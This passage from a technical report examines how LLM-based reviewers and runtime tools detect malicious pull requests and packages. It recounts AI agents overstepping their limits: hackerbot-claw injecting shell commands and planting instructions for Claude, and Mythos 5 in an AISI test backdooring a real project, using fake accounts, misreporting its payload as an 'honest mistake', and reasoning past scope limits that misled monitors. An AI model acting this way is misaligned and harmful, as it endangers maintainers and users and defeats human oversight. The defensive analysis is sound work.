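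If the filter flags the change, a stronger model investigates. It works as an agent, so besides reading the diff, it can open other files, list the commits in the pull request and check the author's history. It can look for a commit that added something suspicious and a later one that removed it, since the final diff would show neither. For dependencies, it can check whether a name imitates a popular package and whether OSV's database lists known problems.

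Because the filter can't look anything up, it accepted web addresses that resembled Datadog's own as legitimate. Datadog fixed this with ordinary code that extracts every address from the change and compares it with a list of known imitations. The filter then gets the result along with the diff. This check is a narrow version of a network call alert, and it takes almost no computing power.

The investigating agent can correct the filter's false alarms but not its misses, because it never sees a change that the filter has cleared. If *r₁* is the filter's recall and *r₂* is the share of the harmful changes it flags that the agent confirms, then:

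recall of the whole system = *r₁* × *r₂*

If a filter catches 90% of harmful changes, the whole system can catch at most 90%, however good the agent is, so Doutre and colleagues made the filter flag changes more readily.

### Anomalicious: judging commits without reading the code

An author's history can make a change look suspicious, but it is weak evidence without the code. In *Anomalicious*, Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tried to find malicious commits from metadata alone. Their tool learns what is normal for a project and for each contributor, then checks every commit against seven rules and flags any commit that breaks enough of them. The rules cover changes to sensitive files (such as build and configuration files), authors who edit files they have never worked on, unusually large changes, contributors with short or odd records, and links to rejected pull requests.

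Anomalicious found the malicious commit in 8 of 15 infected projects. In a separate test on 100 npm projects, it flagged less than 1% of commits in 56 projects and less than 5% in 99.

A team could not expect both results at once, because the two tests used different settings. In the npm test, a commit had to break half of the rules to be flagged, but in the malware test, breaking a third was enough. With the looser setting, the tool flagged about 4% of all commits in each of the two largest infected projects. A similar rate at Datadog would mean about 400 alerts a week. The recall figure is also uncertain, because 13 of the 15 projects had the same malware.

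Fourteen of the 15 malicious commits changed a sensitive file, which supports watching build scripts. But harmless commits often changed sensitive files too. In Angular.js, a framework for building websites, the tool flagged 34 commits, and 29 did not touch the framework's source code. Many updated dependencies or build tools. Gonzalez and colleagues concluded that their reports gave maintainers too little insight into the purpose of each commit. BewAIre's model can often infer a commit's purpose from its code.

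All seven commits that Anomalicious missed came from authors it had classed as trusted. An attacker using a stolen account, as in the Miasma attack, also gets the owner's good record. BewAIre's investigating agent could make the same mistake if it gives much weight to an author's history. A week-old account is a reason for suspicion, but an old account should count for little as evidence that a change is safe.

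### Three false alerts a week, or forty

BewAIre's early prototypes flagged more than 10% of harmless changes. At 10,000 pull requests a week, that would be about 1,000 false alerts. Lamb and colleagues report that six months of work reduced the rate to 0.03%, or about three a week. Suppose one change a week is harmful and BewAIre catches 87% of harmful changes. Its precision is then:

0.87 / (0.87 + 3) ≈ 22%

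Security engineers would open three or four false alerts for every real one. Three false alerts a week, at 15 minutes each, would take 45 minutes. If a harmful change arrived only once a month, precision would fall to about 6%, but the workload would barely change.

Datadog did not publish the 87%. It follows from the balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall (*r*) and the share of harmless changes that raise no alert (1 − *f*):

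balanced accuracy = (*r* + 1 − *f*) / 2

Lamb and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of at least 93.5%. With *f* at 0.03%, that implies a recall of at least 2 × 0.935 − 0.9997, or about 87%. Balanced accuracy is the right measure here because ordinary accuracy means little when nearly every change is harmless. In a week with one harmful change in 10,000, a system that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate.

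Datadog reports an overall accuracy of at least 99.3%. If BewAIre missed 13% of the harmful changes and raised almost no false alarms, an error rate of 0.7% means that only about 5% of the test set was harmful. A set of 600 pull requests would have contained about 31 harmful ones, and BewAIre would have missed four. With so few examples, the true recall could easily be 75% or 95%.

The test set is also too small to establish a false positive rate of 0.03%. Lamb and colleagues describe it as hundreds of pull requests. A single false alarm among 900 harmless changes would be a rate of 0.11%, and a rate of 0.03% means about one false alarm in every 3,300 harmless changes.

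The figure could instead come from the several months when BewAIre ran in shadow mode, reviewing real pull requests while security staff checked each alert. At that rate, ten weeks at Datadog's volume would produce about 30 false alerts, enough for a reasonable estimate. But the staff didn't check the changes that BewAIre had cleared, so shadow mode provides little evidence about recall.

Lamb and colleagues also report that BewAIre caught every malicious commit tied to the npm attacks in Datadog's own collection. The result is encouraging, but the test was not a strong one, because they had tuned the system on real attacks and the model's training data may have included descriptions of the famous ones. The harmful changes BewAIre missed in the main test may have been among the simulated attacks, which Datadog designed to be hard to detect.

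The two-stage version has a more precise published test. On 690 diffs, adding the investigating agent reduced false positives from 17 to 0 and raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86%. The number of errors follows from the accuracy:

| | Accuracy | Errors in 690 diffs | False alarms | Missed harmful changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 97.4% | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| Filter and investigating agent | 99.86% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

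The remaining error is a miss. It is presumably the same one in both rows, because the agent was not given changes that the filter had cleared.

The filter's 17 false alarms are at least 2.5% of the harmless diffs, about 80 times the rate that Lamb and colleagues reported for the original system. The filter is designed to err on the side of flagging changes and uses a cheaper model, and the test diffs may be harder than ordinary ones. If that rate held in daily use, the agent would investigate about 250 harmless changes a week.

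Zero false alarms in the test does not mean a rate of zero. There were at most 690 harmless diffs, and if the true rate were 0.43%, a test of that size would still produce no false alarms one time in 20:

(1 − 0.0043)^690 ≈ 0.05

At that rate, Datadog would get about 43 false alerts a week and precision would be about 2%. The real rate may be far lower, but Datadog does not appear to have published a count of false alerts from daily use of the two-stage version.

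### What splitting a large diff costs

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Lamb and colleagues found that BewAIre's judgments got worse on very large diffs, which are also a good place to hide malicious code. The system therefore splits a large diff into pieces, cutting between files if it can, otherwise between lines, and within a line only if it must. The model judges each piece separately, and the whole diff gets the most severe verdict.

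Every extra piece is another chance of a false alarm. If the model wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability *f*, and its errors on different pieces are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* pieces is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

The table uses the two false positive rates from Datadog's tests as if they applied to single pieces:

| Pieces | False alarms at 0.03% per piece | False alarms at 2.5% per piece |
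|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 2.5% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 16% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 40% |
| 100 | 3% | 92% |

In practice the rate should rise more slowly, because the pieces of one diff resemble each other and the model will tend to be either right about all of them or wrong about all of them. But a filter that flags code readily will still send a large share of big dependency updates to the investigating agent.

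Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with a similar rule in *Leveraging Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection*. Their model scored each piece of a package from 0 to 1, and they classified the package by its highest score. With a threshold of 0.5 for calling a package malicious, precision was 60%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increased precision to 96%.

Splitting can also hide an attack. If one piece reads a password from an environment variable and another sends data to an outside address, each may look like ordinary code. Nguyen and colleagues divided the same packages in two ways. Their model caught 56% of the malicious packages when the pieces had a fixed length, and 73% when the pieces followed data from its source to where the program used it, such as from an environment variable to a network call. The model was small and old. The second method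 also found no path to follow in 44% of the malicious packages, often because the code was disguised, so a team could use it only in addition to ordinary splitting.

A simpler remedy is for a tool to search the entire diff for the four signals before splitting it, then give the model a short list of the matches with every piece. When the model reads the piece with the network call, the list would include the password read in another file of the same change. Datadog's filter already gets the results of the address check this way.

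Larger context windows would reduce the need for splitting but would not guarantee a better review. In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) found that language-model reviewers catch fewer attacks when they review harmful and ordinary changes together.

Some files are too big even for current models. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of scanner, each with three models, on 512 npm package files of more than 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Depending on the scanner and model, only 69% to 86% of the files could be analysed, and 28% to 40% of the malicious ones were missed, counting unreadable files as misses.

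CASHEWS, a tool developed at Socket and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, shrinks such files before a model reads them. It decodes disguised text, removes irrelevant code and shortens long strings. If a file is still too big, the scanner reads only the three pieces with the most sensitive operations. This reduced misses to between 16% and 22%, but the highest false positive rate rose from 1.2% to 2.9%. Some malicious code went unread because it was in a lower-ranked piece. Reading three pieces of the biggest files nearly doubled the cost for one scanner.

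BewAIre limits how many times it will split a diff, because reviews could otherwise take too long. A diff that reaches that limit should go to a person, since treating the unread part as harmless would give the largest changes the least scrutiny.

### From pull requests to whole packages

Datadog also uses BewAIre to scan dependencies, which are usually much larger than pull requests. The filter can read a package in pieces, but the investigating agent often could not fit the whole package into its context window. Doutre and colleagues compared several solutions on malicious packages from their collection:

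| What the agent gets | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole package if it fits; otherwise the filter's verdict stands | 94.1% |
| Pieces made with the filter's splitting method | 93.7% |
| Larger pieces sized for the agent, where one malicious piece condemns the package | 94.9% |
| A map of the code, from which the agent chooses files to open | 95.2% |

The score is the share of correct verdicts multiplied by the share of runs that finished without an error. Datadog chose the map, which lists each file's path, size and function locations. The agent can open two distant files and connect code that reads a password in one with a network call in the other. The map also eliminated the failed runs and cost much less than sending the whole package.

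The scores differ only slightly. Every package in this comparison was malicious, so it could not measure false alarms, which are the main drawback of labeling a whole package malicious because of one piece.

The finished system caught 95.5% of confirmed malicious packages. GuardDog, Datadog's rule-based scanner, caught 89.9% in the study by Guo and colleagues, but on different packages. Doutre and colleagues say BewAIre's false positive rate on packages is low but give no figure, so its precision is unknown.

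They estimate the cost by assuming that the filter clears 95% of packages. Every package then incurs the filter's cost, and one in 20 also incurs the agent's:

| Package size | Filter | Agent, if it runs | Average cost per package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median (5,000 tokens) | $0.016 | $0.17 | $0.025 |
| 90th percentile (87,000 tokens) | $0.038 | $0.686 | $0.072 |

The team from the Socket section, which had up to 3,200 packages a week to scan, would pay about $80 a week at the median cost. Very large packages would raise the bill, but BewAIre reduces it by storing each verdict so that it does not scan the same package twice. For an update, it can also review only the difference between the old and new versions. Even if a pull request cost as much to review as a median package, 10,000 a week would cost about $250, so price is no longer much of an obstacle to having a model read every change.

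BewAIre also checks npm and PyPI every ten minutes for new versions of packages that Datadog or its customers use. In May 2026 it detected a malicious release of node-ipc, a JavaScript package, within five minutes. Datadog's researchers check these verdicts by hand and published this one to customers less than 50 minutes after the release. A project that waits a day before installing new versions would have had time to act on the warning.

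### hackerbot-claw: an alert 16 seconds too late

In February 2026 BewAIre faced an attacker that was an AI agent, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw that was looking for public projects with insecure CI workflows. According to Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, the account's profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*, count 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments from the account across nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March.

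Two of the pull requests went to datadog-iac-scanner, a public Datadog project that checks infrastructure settings. They appeared to add documentation, but the file names contained commands. An existing workflow copied the names of changed documentation files into a shell script without treating them as plain text, so the CI runner executed the commands before any merge.

Hamsen and colleagues published the times of the main events on 27 February, in UTC:

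| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:26:25 | The agent opens the first pull request |
| 5:26:42 | The CI runner executes the command, which fails |
| 5:26:58 | BewAIre alerts the security team |
| 5:44:30 | The agent opens the second pull request |
| 5:44:45 | The CI runner executes the command again |
| 5:46:45 | The agent pushes a harmless commit to a new branch |
| 16:28:00 | Datadog merges a fix for the workflow |

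BewAIre raised the alert 33 seconds after the pull request opened, which is very fast for a review. But the CI runner had run the command after only 17 seconds, before anyone could have read the alert, and Datadog was lucky that this first attempt failed.

The team then had 18 minutes before the second pull request. The workflow was still active, and this time the attack gave the agent enough access to push a commit. An alert that only notifies people is too slow for this kind of attack. After a malicious verdict, the team could automatically block the author and suspend the project's workflows until someone has checked, which would cause little disruption if there really are only three false alerts a week.

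Alerts on the four signals would probably have missed both pull requests. The changes added no dependency and edited no build script, and a tool that sorts files by path would have treated them as documentation. The command did make a network call, but it was encoded and placed in a file name, which a search of the added lines would not cover. BewAIre's filter recognised and decoded it. According to Doutre and colleagues, the investigating agent added that the pull request author's account was seven days old and had no followers.

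A narrow rule could also have caught this attack, since harmless file names almost never contain shell commands, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand. The underlying flaw was easier to anticipate. As with Nx, a build script alert could have prompted a reviewer to question the insecure workflow when someone first added it.

Datadog's other protections limited the damage. The workflow had permission to write to the repository, but company-wide rules stopped it from changing the main branch, moving tags or approving pull requests. It also had no access to critical secrets.

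Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security, fared much worse in the same campaign. Sharma reports that the agent opened a pull request altering a build step, and a workflow ran the altered version with access to a powerful token. Nineteen minutes later, someone used the stolen token to push a commit directly to the repository. The attacker then made the repository private and deleted years of releases.

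A company that buys Datadog's product may get less coverage than Datadog itself has. In late 2025, Datadog's documentation described the product as a preview that supported only the default branches of GitHub repositories. Miasma put most of its commits on side branches, so a team using the preview would have needed another way to scan them.

### Instructions aimed at the reviewer

A language model that reviews strangers' code also reads any text they have written to influence it. About two hours after the first pull request, hackerbot-claw opened two issues (public bug reports or requests) in the repository for Datadog's main monitoring program. Both contained instructions for Claude, which Datadog used in a workflow that assigned issues to teams. Claude identified the instructions as an attack and did not follow them. Issues don't change files, so a diff alert would have had no changes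 to check.

In another project, the agent replaced CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's rule file. The project's review workflow loaded the replacement from the pull request, so Claude had the attacker's instructions when it started the review. Claude refused to follow them and warned the maintainers. The workflow should have loaded the file from the main branch, and a scanner should load its settings from there too.

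Attempts to manipulate models sometimes succeed. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of manipulating Claude Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance of manipulating the older Sonnet 4.5. For Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, the chance was 58.4% after ten attempts. Newer models have since replaced all three. Datadog's testers have tried to fool BewAIre in this way so that the team could improve it.

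These figures point to a weakness in the two-stage design. The filter runs on an older or cheaper model, which is probably easier to manipulate, and it can clear a change without further review. Datadog could reduce the risk by sending some changes, such as edits to workflows and release scripts, to the investigating agent whatever the filter decides. If these edits make up 7% of pull requests, as CI files did in Ghaleb's sample, the agent would investigate about 700 more changes a week, which would cost about $120 at the price of a median package.

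## The myNetwork pull request: an AI agent submits hidden malware

In July 2026, five months after hackerbot-claw, another AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, opened a malicious pull request on GitHub to plant a hidden program in myNetwork, an open-source project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well models could break into a simulated computer network. myNetwork had no connection to the test, and nobody had asked the model to attack it.

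AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the test, with seven models and two versions of the network. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the actions were steps in a few connected efforts. AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so they reached the internet without breaking out of their test environment. It had also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous hacking activity. In some runs, agents on the harder network were mistakenly given the instructions for the easier one, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*, an article for Socket, reports that the prompt in the two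 most serious Mythos 5 runs put the intended way into the network off limits. The mistake may have pushed the agents towards other routes, but AISI does not think it fully explains their behaviour, because an agent sometimes overstepped even when it had the instructions it needed.

### A bug fix with a hidden program

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. The agent searched the internet for words from the simulated network's theme and found a repository whose name matched one of them. The repository led it to a developer whose email domain also appeared in records inside the network. Both matches were coincidences. The agent planned to put malware in the developer's software, wait for an automatic update to install it on a machine in the simulated network, and then take over that machine. The plan could not have worked because the network had no connection to the project.

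The pull request contained a working bug fix and a dropper, a small program that downloads and runs another one. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent went through three versions of the payload, replacing each one after someone objected. If the maintainer had merged the change, the malware would have reached anyone who worked on the code and, after the next release, anyone who downloaded the installers.

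No published account mentions a diff alert on myNetwork. The last column of this table is therefore an inference from descriptions of the three payloads:

| Signal | Reported in the payloads | Would an alert have fired? |
|---|---|---|
| Network call | A download of another script | Probably, unless the code disguised the call |
| Environment variable read | A check meant to prevent the code from running in CI | Probably, because programs usually recognise a CI runner by its environment variables |
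| New dependency | None | No |
| Build script change | A step that ran after installation | Probably, if the tool's list included the file |

Each version of the payload may have had only some of these features, so it might have raised only one or two alerts. The download and the install step are stronger evidence than the others, since few bug fixes need either.

The CI check is harder to interpret. It does not steal secrets, and a tool that prioritizes variables with names like "token" or "password" would rank it low. Some legitimate install scripts also skip CI, for example because they set up tools that only developers need. But a reviewer who sees this check next to a download has good reason to read the rest of the change closely.

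The check also shows an advantage of reading code over running it. A tool that ran the pull request on a CI runner and watched for suspicious behaviour might have detected nothing, because the program was designed to stay inactive there. A diff alert does not run the code, so the check could not have hidden the download from it and would itself have been an additional signal.

### How a student stopped the attack

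Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, read the code and warned the maintainer that it contained malware. The agent argued with Demir in the pull request and kept urging the maintainer to merge. It also commented from a second account, posing as a myNetwork user who had reviewed the change and found it safe.

Demir did not know that an AI agent controlled both accounts, and told Reuters that their replies had caused some self-doubt. Demir resolved that doubt by running the code in isolation and evaluating it with Claude's help. The test briefly let the agent run commands inside Demir's container, but the agent did not escape or obtain any credentials. The maintainer then confirmed that the change contained a dropper and closed the pull request.

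AISI discovered the attack separately. On 28 July, its security team noticed through general security monitoring that data was leaving a test machine over Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour. Nothing was monitoring the agents' actions in real time.

AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". myNetwork was lucky that a stranger with the right skills looked at the change and did not give up. An alert could have shown the maintainer the download and the install step before the argument began. The maintainer would still have had to judge them, but would not have had to decide whether to believe one stranger or two others.

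### A new check after every push

After Demir's warning, the agent edited its earlier posts and rewrote its branch's history, which removed the old code from view. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the agent called the problem an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct it, while trying to add malicious code again.

A tool that scanned the pull request only when it opened would have missed the later payloads. The tool should scan after every push and apply each verdict only to the commit it scanned. Human approval should likewise apply only to the commit that was reviewed. GitHub has a setting that cancels existing approvals when someone pushes new code, and a team that relies on diff alerts should turn it on.

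The tool should compare each push with the last version a reviewer saw, in addition to the usual comparison with the merge base. This would expose a new download added in a supposed fix. An author can remove the earlier version from the branch, so the tool has to keep its own copy.

The old alert should also stay open when the new version is clean. Removing a questionable line usually solves the problem, but if the line was part of a dropper, removing it doesn't make the author trustworthy. A maintainer should then decide whether to accept anything else from that account.

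Rechecking could produce many repeated alerts. Suppose 50 pull requests a week each raise one alert and receive five pushes. If every push raised the alert again, reviewers would get 250 alerts, which at five minutes each would take about 21 hours to review instead of about four. The tool can avoid this by reporting a finding once and raising it again only if the flagged code changes. It should identify the finding by the code rather than the commit, because Git gives every rewritten commit a new identifier even when the code is the same.

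### Comments and endorsements

The agent timed the comments from its two accounts to make them seem unrelated. It also sent five file transfers under invented names. Two contained malware, and the agent used the other three to try to persuade the maintainer to merge and release the change. All this took the agent very little effort, so an endorsement from an unknown account is close to worthless as evidence.

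Comments and endorsements should therefore never lower an alert's severity or close it. They can reasonably raise the severity, since Demir's warning was also a comment from a stranger. At worst, a false warning makes a maintainer spend a few minutes on harmless code, while a false endorsement can put malware in a release. Only a named maintainer should be able to dismiss an alert, and they should give a reason that refers to the code.

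This matters most when a language model does the reviewing. XenoSpectrum reports that in five of eight other Mythos 5 runs Anthropic examined, the model expected an AI system to review its code and tried to embed instructions for it. In the myNetwork run, the agent also hid instructions in an issue on a related project, myPhotos. The instructions did not appear on the web page, but a coding agent that fetched the issue's text would have received them.

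A team can withhold the pull request discussion from a model that reviews code, because the model doesn't need it. The model still has to read the diff, which can also contain instructions. Simple pattern searches for the four signals are a useful second check, because instructions in the text don't change what they match.

### Why the agent kept going

Many companies monitor the reasoning their agents write while they work, but follow-up investigations of this incident give reviewers reasons to be careful with it. AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses in October 2026. In AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the maintainer was a simulated character.

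The researchers restarted the task from the point where the agent was about to submit the malicious code. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary, and the researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Another AI system simulated the results of the agent's actions, so nothing reached the real internet. In separate trials, the researchers asked the model directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was allowed.

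With about four added pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every trial, even with all 16 pieces. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

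Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the repository contained a rule file for Claude Code. Others were that the maintainer's profile mentioned AI coding tools and that the maintainer merged pull requests within about a minute of opening them. All of this is normal for someone who uses coding agents. The researchers collected 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the agent continue.

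Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion helped them finish the task. But they had no detailed information about the training and describe their evidence as indirect.

Such reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that its own monitor, which reads transcripts afterward, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's separate incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A diff alert depends only on the code, so it fires when the agent adds a download to an install step, whether or not the agent thinks the maintainer is real.

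The researchers also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, each with a hacking challenge and an outside party that the model had no permission to attack. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and why it held back when it did not:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
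| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network. Opus 4.8 reached its context limit in about three-quarters of its runs and might have attacked more often with a larger limit. Every scenario was a hacking challenge with the classifiers off, so these rates don't indicate how often an agent would do this while fixing an ordinary bug.

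The last column matters for alerts because a model held back mainly by obstacles may attack where there are fewer. A required check that blocks the merge adds an obstacle, and it works even when the model has no objection to the attack.

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have helped its newer models do better, while AISI cannot rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the test. The newer models considered that they might be in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Even if recognition played no part, Opus 5.5, which never attacked in 300 runs, could still have a true attack rate of up to about 1%. These results don't justify relaxing a team's checks.

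### Code that runs before review

In another Mythos 5 run, malicious code ran on GitHub's own machines without anyone merging it. The agent put the code in setup.py, a build script for Python packages, in repositories that Dependabot processed. Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing dependency updates, can run a project's setup code to identify its dependencies. According to Gooding, the agent's script ran in at least 53 of Dependabot's containers. AISI found no sign that it escaped from them or compromised GitHub's underlying systems.

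An alert on setup.py would probably have fired, but a person would have read it too late. Teams should assume that some automated tool will run new code before a reviewer sees it. If a team controls the order in which its tools run, it should finish scanning for build script changes before any tool installs or builds the code. Tools that have to run unreviewed code need an isolated machine with no secrets and very limited internet access. Isolation worked for Demir and seems to have worked for Dependabot.

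It failed in a separate test that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the real internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Gooding reports that the package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it, and that it stole credentials from one of them, a security company's automated scanner.

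The malware scanner ran the package on a machine that held secrets. A scanner that only reads the code, as Socket's does, avoids this risk.

A diff alert could not have stopped the upload, because the agent published the package directly to PyPI without a pull request. A project would have had a change to check only if someone had added the package as a dependency, and the 15 systems ran it without that step.

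## Mozilla's clean-repository demonstration and monitoring at run time

A diff alert can find harmful code only in the files it compares. In June 2026, 0DIN, a Mozilla team that rewards people for finding flaws in AI systems, demonstrated an attack that keeps the harmful code outside those files. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a repository in which every file looked ordinary. A developer asked Claude Code to get the project running, and a few steps later an attacker's server controlled the developer's machine.

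### An error message that led to a harmful command

The repository's instructions described a normal installation followed by one setup command. Claude Code installed the project and tried to use it, but the software stopped with an error message that named the setup command. Claude Code then ran that command, as most developers would. The command started a script that looked up a setting in DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses, and ran the returned value as a command. The attacker could then do anything the developer could on that machine, including read secrets from environment variables.

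The harmful text was never in the repository's files, so comparing files could not have found it. The attacker could also replace it at any time without a commit, so even a reviewer who looked up the setting would not know what it would contain the next day.

The line that fetched outside text and ran it was in the repository, so Hall and Engelbrecht go too far when they write that no scanner would ever catch the attack. If the line had arrived in a pull request and the tool's list included the setup script, a build script alert would have fired. A network alert might have missed it, since many rules search for web requests and this was a name lookup. A reviewer could have objected to the line without knowing what it would fetch. However, many legitimate installers also download a script and run it, so a rule against this would raise some false alerts.

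The developer in the demonstration had no pull request to check because the whole project came from a stranger, with no trusted earlier version to compare it with. As with Miasma's settings files that run commands, the remedy is to scan the full contents of an unfamiliar repository before an agent opens it.

Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that coding agents show developers everything a setup command will run, including anything its scripts fetch. This would work only if the agent then ran the same copy it had shown, because the server could return something different on a second request. Anthropic does not appear to have responded publicly. Hall and Engelbrecht demonstrated one successful attack and reported no success rate, so their demonstration does not show how often Claude Code would run such a command.

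### Plugin4Shell: a different version under the same hash

Pinning outside code to a commit hash protects against moved tags, like those in the tj-actions attack, but only if the tool that downloads the code checks what it received. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* revealed that four coding agents did not make this check. AIR sells protection for agent add-ons such as plugins, which give an agent new tools or instructions. Plugin marketplaces often pin each plugin to a reviewed commit.

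The agents asked Git for the reviewed commit but never checked that they had received it. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could give a branch a misleading name that made Git supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), an article for The Next Web, the fix takes one line. After downloading the code, the agent checks which commit it has and stops if that is not the reviewed commit.

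Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages in late September:

| Agent | Response | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 | Anthropic released it in June; the release notes do not mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | The list of changes mentions the new check; AIR confirmed the fix in August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | AIR told all four vendors about the flaw in June |
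| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google is retiring the product |

Digital Matters reports that the flaw had no CVE identifier in mid-September. A tool that searches for known vulnerabilities by identifier would therefore not have warned a team that its agents were out of date.

An attacker first needs control of a plugin's repository, which they could get by stealing a maintainer's account. AIR, which has a commercial interest in the threat, reports that repository takeovers had already affected 925 skills (a kind of add-on) used by 134,000 agents. AIR explains that a marketplace could block the main version of the attack by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, which rejects branch names that look like hashes. That would not have protected Gemini CLI, which had a slightly different flaw.

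A diff alert on the user's project could not have fired, because the pin stayed the same. Claude Code's plugins run outside any sandbox with all of the user's permissions, according to Red Hat (2026), so the replacement code would have had the same access. A team could avoid relying on the pin by keeping a copy of each reviewed plugin in its own repository and having its agents load that copy. Any change to the plugin would then appear in a diff.

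### How Harden-Runner learns what a build contacts

Another way to find such code is to record what it does when it runs. Harden-Runner, the StepSecurity tool that detected the tj-actions attack, does this on CI runners. According to StepSecurity's *Harden-Runner*, the tool records the domain names and addresses that a job (one part of a CI workflow, such as running the tests) contacts, the programs it starts, and the names of files it writes. The tool links each event to the workflow step that caused it.

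Of the four signals, these records cover network calls best. A new dependency or a changed build script shows up only through what it does, such as starting a program or contacting an address. The records don't include environment variable reads, which are hard to observe from outside because a program normally reads the variables from its own memory without calling the operating system.

Harden-Runner uses a job's past runs to build a list of the addresses it normally contacts, called the baseline. StepSecurity's *Baseline* explains that a job starts in a learning state, during which the tool collects these addresses. By default, the tool starts to report addresses outside the baseline after 100 runs. It labels a job stable if the baseline has not changed for 50 runs and unstable if it has. A team can change these thresholds or base them on days instead of runs.

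The default works better for jobs that run often. If each of the imaginary team's 500 weekly pull requests triggers one test run, the tool finishes learning the test job's baseline in about a working day. For a release job that runs once a week, this takes almost two years, and release jobs often hold the most valuable secrets, such as the npm token in the Nx attack. A lower threshold would shorten the wait but cause more false alerts about addresses the job contacts only occasionally. A malicious address contacted while the tool is still learning can also enter the baseline, so someone should read the baseline before relying on it.

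The stable label does not guarantee that false alerts are rare. Suppose each harmless run has a 5.8% chance of contacting a new address. The job would still go 50 runs without one about one time in 20:

(1 − 0.058)^50 ≈ 0.05

At that rate, 500 runs a week would produce 29 false alerts. The true rate may be much lower. A team can measure it from the baseline's change log, which lists each added address and when it appeared.

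### Audit mode, block mode and the single alert

In audit mode, Harden-Runner records outbound connections and blocks only those to addresses that StepSecurity lists as linked to current attacks. For any other new address, the team gets an alert after the connection, which may already have sent out a stolen secret.

Block mode stops every connection to an address that is not on an approved list. StepSecurity can suggest a list based on the job's current and past runs. Blocking can prevent a theft, but it also breaks a build when a harmless change needs a new address, so someone has to keep the list up to date.

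Neither mode gives much protection when an attacker uses a familiar address, as the Shai-Hulud worm did with GitHub. On Linux, Harden-Runner can record the path of each web request, which could help an investigator find an upload to an unfamiliar repository. But the baseline contains only addresses, so the upload would not count as new.

On a pull request, the result appears as a check. According to StepSecurity's *GitHub Checks*, the check fails if any of the pull request's workflow runs made an unexpected outbound call. A person can then look at the address and approve the failed check, which makes it pass.

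According to StepSecurity's *Anomalous Outbound Network Calls*, each job produces only one notification for a new address, because the address joins the baseline after that run. This prevents a harmless new service from causing an alert on every later run. But the address joins the baseline whether or not anyone has read the notification, so if a malicious call gets past the reviewer once, the same job can contact that address again without an alert.

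This could also weaken the check on a pull request, because a second push might pass if the first had already added the address to the baseline. A team should test this case before requiring the check for merging. It is safer to keep a failed check open until a named person approves the address, for the same reason that a diff alert should stay open after the author removes the suspicious line.

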